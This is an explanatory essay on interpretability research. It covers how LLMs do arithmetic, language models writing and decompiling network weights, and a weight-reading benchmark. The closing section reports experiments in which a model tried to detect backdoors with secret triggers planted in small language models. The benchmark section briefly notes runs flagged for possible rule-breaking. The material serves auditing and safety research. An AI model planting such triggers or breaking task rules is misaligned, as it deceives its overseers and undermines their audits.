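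Llama3-8B had more matching neurons on average for problems it got wrong than for problems it got right, so its mistakes don't come from a shortage of rules. On the problems it got wrong, the matching neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

A program based on this account would have thousands of weighted rules for each operation and would still get some answers wrong. The carrying method takes a few lines and is always right, so someone who wants to replace the model's arithmetic should use it and ignore the network. But predicting the model's mistakes requires the rules and their exact strengths, so a faithful explanation would be much longer than the best program for the task.

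### One method or many rules?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion. They studied three models of similar size, including two that Nikankin and colleagues had used, on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number a roughly as a combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

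This is a line together with four circles, which they call a helix. To add 27 and 45 on the circle with T = 10, where each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees, start with their angles, 252 and 180 degrees. These sum to 432 degrees, or 72 after removing a full turn, which is the position for numbers ending in 2. On the circle with T = 100, the angles are 97.2 and 162 degrees, and their sum, 259.2, is the position of 72. This is close to the wave method that the small transformer used for modular addition.

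To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum and replaced its internal state for the first number with the fitted helix for a different number. At the best layer, this moved the model towards the new answer 86% as much as copying in that number's complete state did. A standard statistical summary, also with nine dimensions, reached 74%.

They traced the steps in detail in only one model, GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that helix into an answer. For the other two models, the main evidence for this method is that the helix for the sum appears inside them, but it could also appear if a model computed the sum another way.

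The helix also doesn't fully explain how these models handle numbers. It did worse than the statistical summary on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5. GPT-J gets only 80.5% of the sums right, so if it uses this method, it does so unreliably.

Other studies fall in between. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents evidence that separate groups of neurons produce each digit of the answer in addition and subtraction, which is more organised than a loose collection of rules. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes the field as split between people who find algorithms and those who find heuristics. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), nobody has yet unified the two.

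The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 responds to a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, which is what the circle with T = 10 represents. Neurons that look like separate rules when studied one at a time could look like a single method when studied together. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such repeating features but consider them only part of the mechanism. Current tests may not distinguish the two accounts, just as tests of the small exclusive-or network supported two different formulas.

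### A network that started as a plan

A network that does contain a short program can be very easy to read. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could write a network's weights directly, a method they called weight-space programming. The best-known result was a network with 20,486 weights that played a miniature version of the video game Breakout. Astra wrote the weights in a single reply, without running any code. Mehta and colleagues' agents, by contrast, revised their hand-written transformers after each test.

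Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, spent three days at the Alan Turing Institute repeating and extending the experiments. Astra's networks reached these scores:

| Game | MIT report | Turing Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517 | 514, 550 and 307 |
| Asterix | 53 | 66 on average |
| Seaquest | 53 | 26 |

The MIT group had compared Astra's Breakout score with the 25 scored by a network of the same design trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. That network was probably a weak baseline. Goworek and colleagues cite another study in which a well-tuned PPO network averaged 679, although the scoring may have differed.

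Astra wasn't simply recalling a network from its training data. The researchers asked it for networks for two new versions of Breakout, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. The new networks averaged 515, while the network for the ordinary game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on these versions.

Language models could write good programs for these games before they could write good networks. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its network scored only about 31. Astra's networks still score only half to two-thirds as much as its programs. Goworek and colleagues therefore suspected that the models first plan a strategy and then translate it into weights. The weights look very different from trained ones:

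| | Astra's network | Claude Opus 5.5's network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weights set | 4% | 6% | nearly all |
| Median size of those weights | 10 | 30 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | 108 | below 9 |

To test this idea, the researchers asked Opus 5.5 and a separate session of Astra to translate Astra's Breakout network into Python. Each received the weights and the rules of the game. They could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network or simulate the game. Opus took about six minutes and Astra about four.

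Both programs produced the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both describe the same mechanism. Two of the network's units encode the ball's direction, four compute where it will come down, and the next layer moves the paddle to that spot. The network does not use the bricks. Opus and Astra could write matching programs even without being told what the game was.

The same two models also decompiled weaker networks that other language models had written, including one that scored only 1, and reproduced those networks' flaws. So the method doesn't depend on the network playing well.

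However, language models wrote every network in these tests. Decompiling one of them recovers the plan it was built from, as it would for a network compiled by Tracr or one from *Spec2Weights*. A trained network doesn't start from a plan, and training can spread one feature over many weights. Success on a network with 815 nonzero weights is therefore no evidence that a trained network with 20,000 would be as easy to decompile. A fairer test would be to decompile a trained Breakout network, since we now know a short program can play the game well.

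The results are also preliminary. Most come from one to five runs, and language models wrote most of the researchers' code, which nobody has independently reviewed. The ban on running the network was only an instruction, although another agent later checked that the models had obeyed it.

### When there is no plan to compile

Breakout suits this approach because the network receives a grid of zeros and ones that already shows where the ball and paddle are. Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits. The input for that task is an ordinary image, and nobody knows a short, accurate set of rules for recognising the digits.

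| Method | Accuracy on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|
| Astra's written networks, average of three | 49.6% |
| Comparing each image with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Trained network of the same design | 96.7% |

Astra's networks detect strokes, loops and patches of ink, and compare them with several hand-drawn versions of each digit. They recognised 74% to 86% of the 0s and 1s but only 17% to 23% of the 9s. When the researchers asked for networks that recognise digits turned on their side, the average accuracy was almost the same, at 49.4%, so Astra was again designing networks rather than remembering them.

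Astra had no access to the images, while the other two methods used 60,000 of them. The comparison shows how much this task depends on information in the data rather than on rules Astra could state, but it doesn't prove that no short program exists. Comparing an image with ten averages takes only a few lines of code, but those averages contain 7,840 numbers, and the method still makes more than five times as many mistakes as the trained network. For tasks like this, most of the program may consist of numbers that no one can usefully read.

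### Can language models read trained weights?

Takehi and colleagues had also reported that Astra could identify what a trained network does from its weights. Goworek and colleagues confirmed this for four game-playing networks. Astra and Opus 5.5 each identified the right game in all 12 attempts, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights.

But identifying the game a network plays is much easier than recovering the algorithm it uses to play. Each first-layer weight in these networks corresponds to a known square of the board and a known kind of object. Plotting the sizes of these weights therefore gives a map of the game, where a person can also spot Breakout's paddle or the walls of Pac-Man's maze.

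The researchers therefore trained networks on three games that weren't in the original test. One was Whac-A-Mole, where the player hits moles by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in every run, but it incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, a falling asteroid has to dodge bullets from a spaceship. Astra identified the goal and the moving hazards but did not identify the ship as the source of the bullets. It could usually locate objects but missed much of what the actions do, and a program for playing the game would need both.

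Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, ran a similar test on image networks with about 125,000 weights. Opus 5.5 saw the weights as text, without any tools, and had to say what the images showed. Several of its answers reveal how much it relied on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of photographs of vehicles and animals:

| Network | Opus 5.5's answer |
|---|---|
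| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 |
| CIFAR-10, with the outputs in a different order | CIFAR-10, with every pair of classes it interpreted wrong |
| CIFAR-10, with shuffled weights | CIFAR-10, at 45% confidence |
| Fast food | CIFAR-10 |
| Japanese characters | MNIST, a set of handwritten digits |
| Satellite images | CIFAR-10 animals |

The reordered network is the most informative. Opus correctly found that the four vehicle outputs formed a group, but gave them the names of the animals that normally have those positions. It had read the grouping from the weights and then filled in the names from memory. With the satellite network, which was 99.57% accurate, it found a feature for dark green and decided that the matching output was "frog", when it was "trees".

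Opus was better at small calculations. From some stored values close to 0.729 (0.9³), it worked out that one network had gone through only about three training updates. But Ahmed found no sign that Opus followed the computation through the middle layers. Most of these tests were single runs. Following 125,000 weights without a calculator may also be impossible for any reader, so the results don't show what a model could do with tools.

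Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, did allow numerical tools, with strict limits on running the networks. Their benchmark has 42 tasks, scored from 0 to 1:

| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Writing a network from nothing | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Repairing a network | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Recognising impossible repairs | 0.492 | 0.260 |
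| Compressing a network without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

GPT-6.1-sol did only 9 of the 13 repair tasks. All the scores are lower bounds, because runs flagged for possible rule-breaking count as zero until someone reviews them.

The high reading scores don't mean that the models can extract algorithms. The reading tasks include identifying which game a network plays and finding a particular kind of attention head in a transformer. Repair comes closer to testing understanding, because the model has to change one behaviour without damaging others. Both models did much worse at it. Marasini and colleagues report that no model came close to matching gradient descent at repairing language models. For up to half of the benchmark's tasks, though, the reference solution used information or methods that the models weren't allowed.

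### A program for the exact part

If only part of a task has a short program, engineers can write that part as code and leave the rest to a network. In a system that adds handwritten numbers, for example, a network could recognise each digit, and a short program could then add the numbers using the carrying method. People could read the program and prove that it correctly adds any digits it receives.

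The whole system would still depend on the network. Adding two three-digit numbers means recognising six digits. If the errors are independent, the trained network above would get all six right about 82% of the time, because 0.967⁶ ≈ 0.82. Comparing images with averages would succeed only 30% of the time, and Astra's networks about 1.5%. The proof does not cover misread digits, but an engineer can conclude from it that a wrong total must come from one.

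This works well because the two parts exchange something simple, a digit from 0 to 9. Readable programs for video games often benefit from a similar division, since they receive object positions as numbers and don't have to find them in an image. In translation, it is much less clear what a network should pass to a program. Grammar has some exact rules, but choosing the right word can depend on the whole text and on knowledge of the world.

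Dividing the work badly between the network and the program can also make a hybrid system look more readable than it is. If the network in a driving system outputs "brake" or "accelerate" and the program only passes the command on, the program is easy to read but doesn't explain how the system chose between them. To judge a hybrid system, people need to know how many of its decisions the program makes.

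### Explaining one behaviour

People can also explain one behaviour of a network without finding a program for everything it does. Nikankin and colleagues' account of arithmetic covers a few thousand neurons per operation in a model with billions of weights. Their account could be enough for someone who only wants to know why the model gets a particular subtraction wrong.

Such an explanation may not extend far beyond the prompts used to find it. Nikankin and colleagues used problems written in digits that the model answered correctly, with numbers short enough to be single tokens. The same model might use other neurons for problems written in words or code, a possibility that *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines. Even among the four basic operations, about 45% of the neurons important for each one are unique to it.

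Researchers who choose behaviours one at a time can also miss the ones they don't know about. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish after a secret trigger word. Astra couldn't run any code. It identified the model with the trigger in all 10 attempts when the gibberish examples had been mixed in throughout training. When those examples came only at the end, it was right in 7 out of 10 attempts, which could easily be luck.

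Astra never found the trigger word or the behaviour it caused. In a harder test, the researchers hid a backdoor in one of two small add-ons to a language model. Astra did no better than chance at picking the add-on with the backdoor, and none of its 64 attempts identified the trigger or its effect. A perfect explanation of the model's arithmetic would not help an auditor find either.
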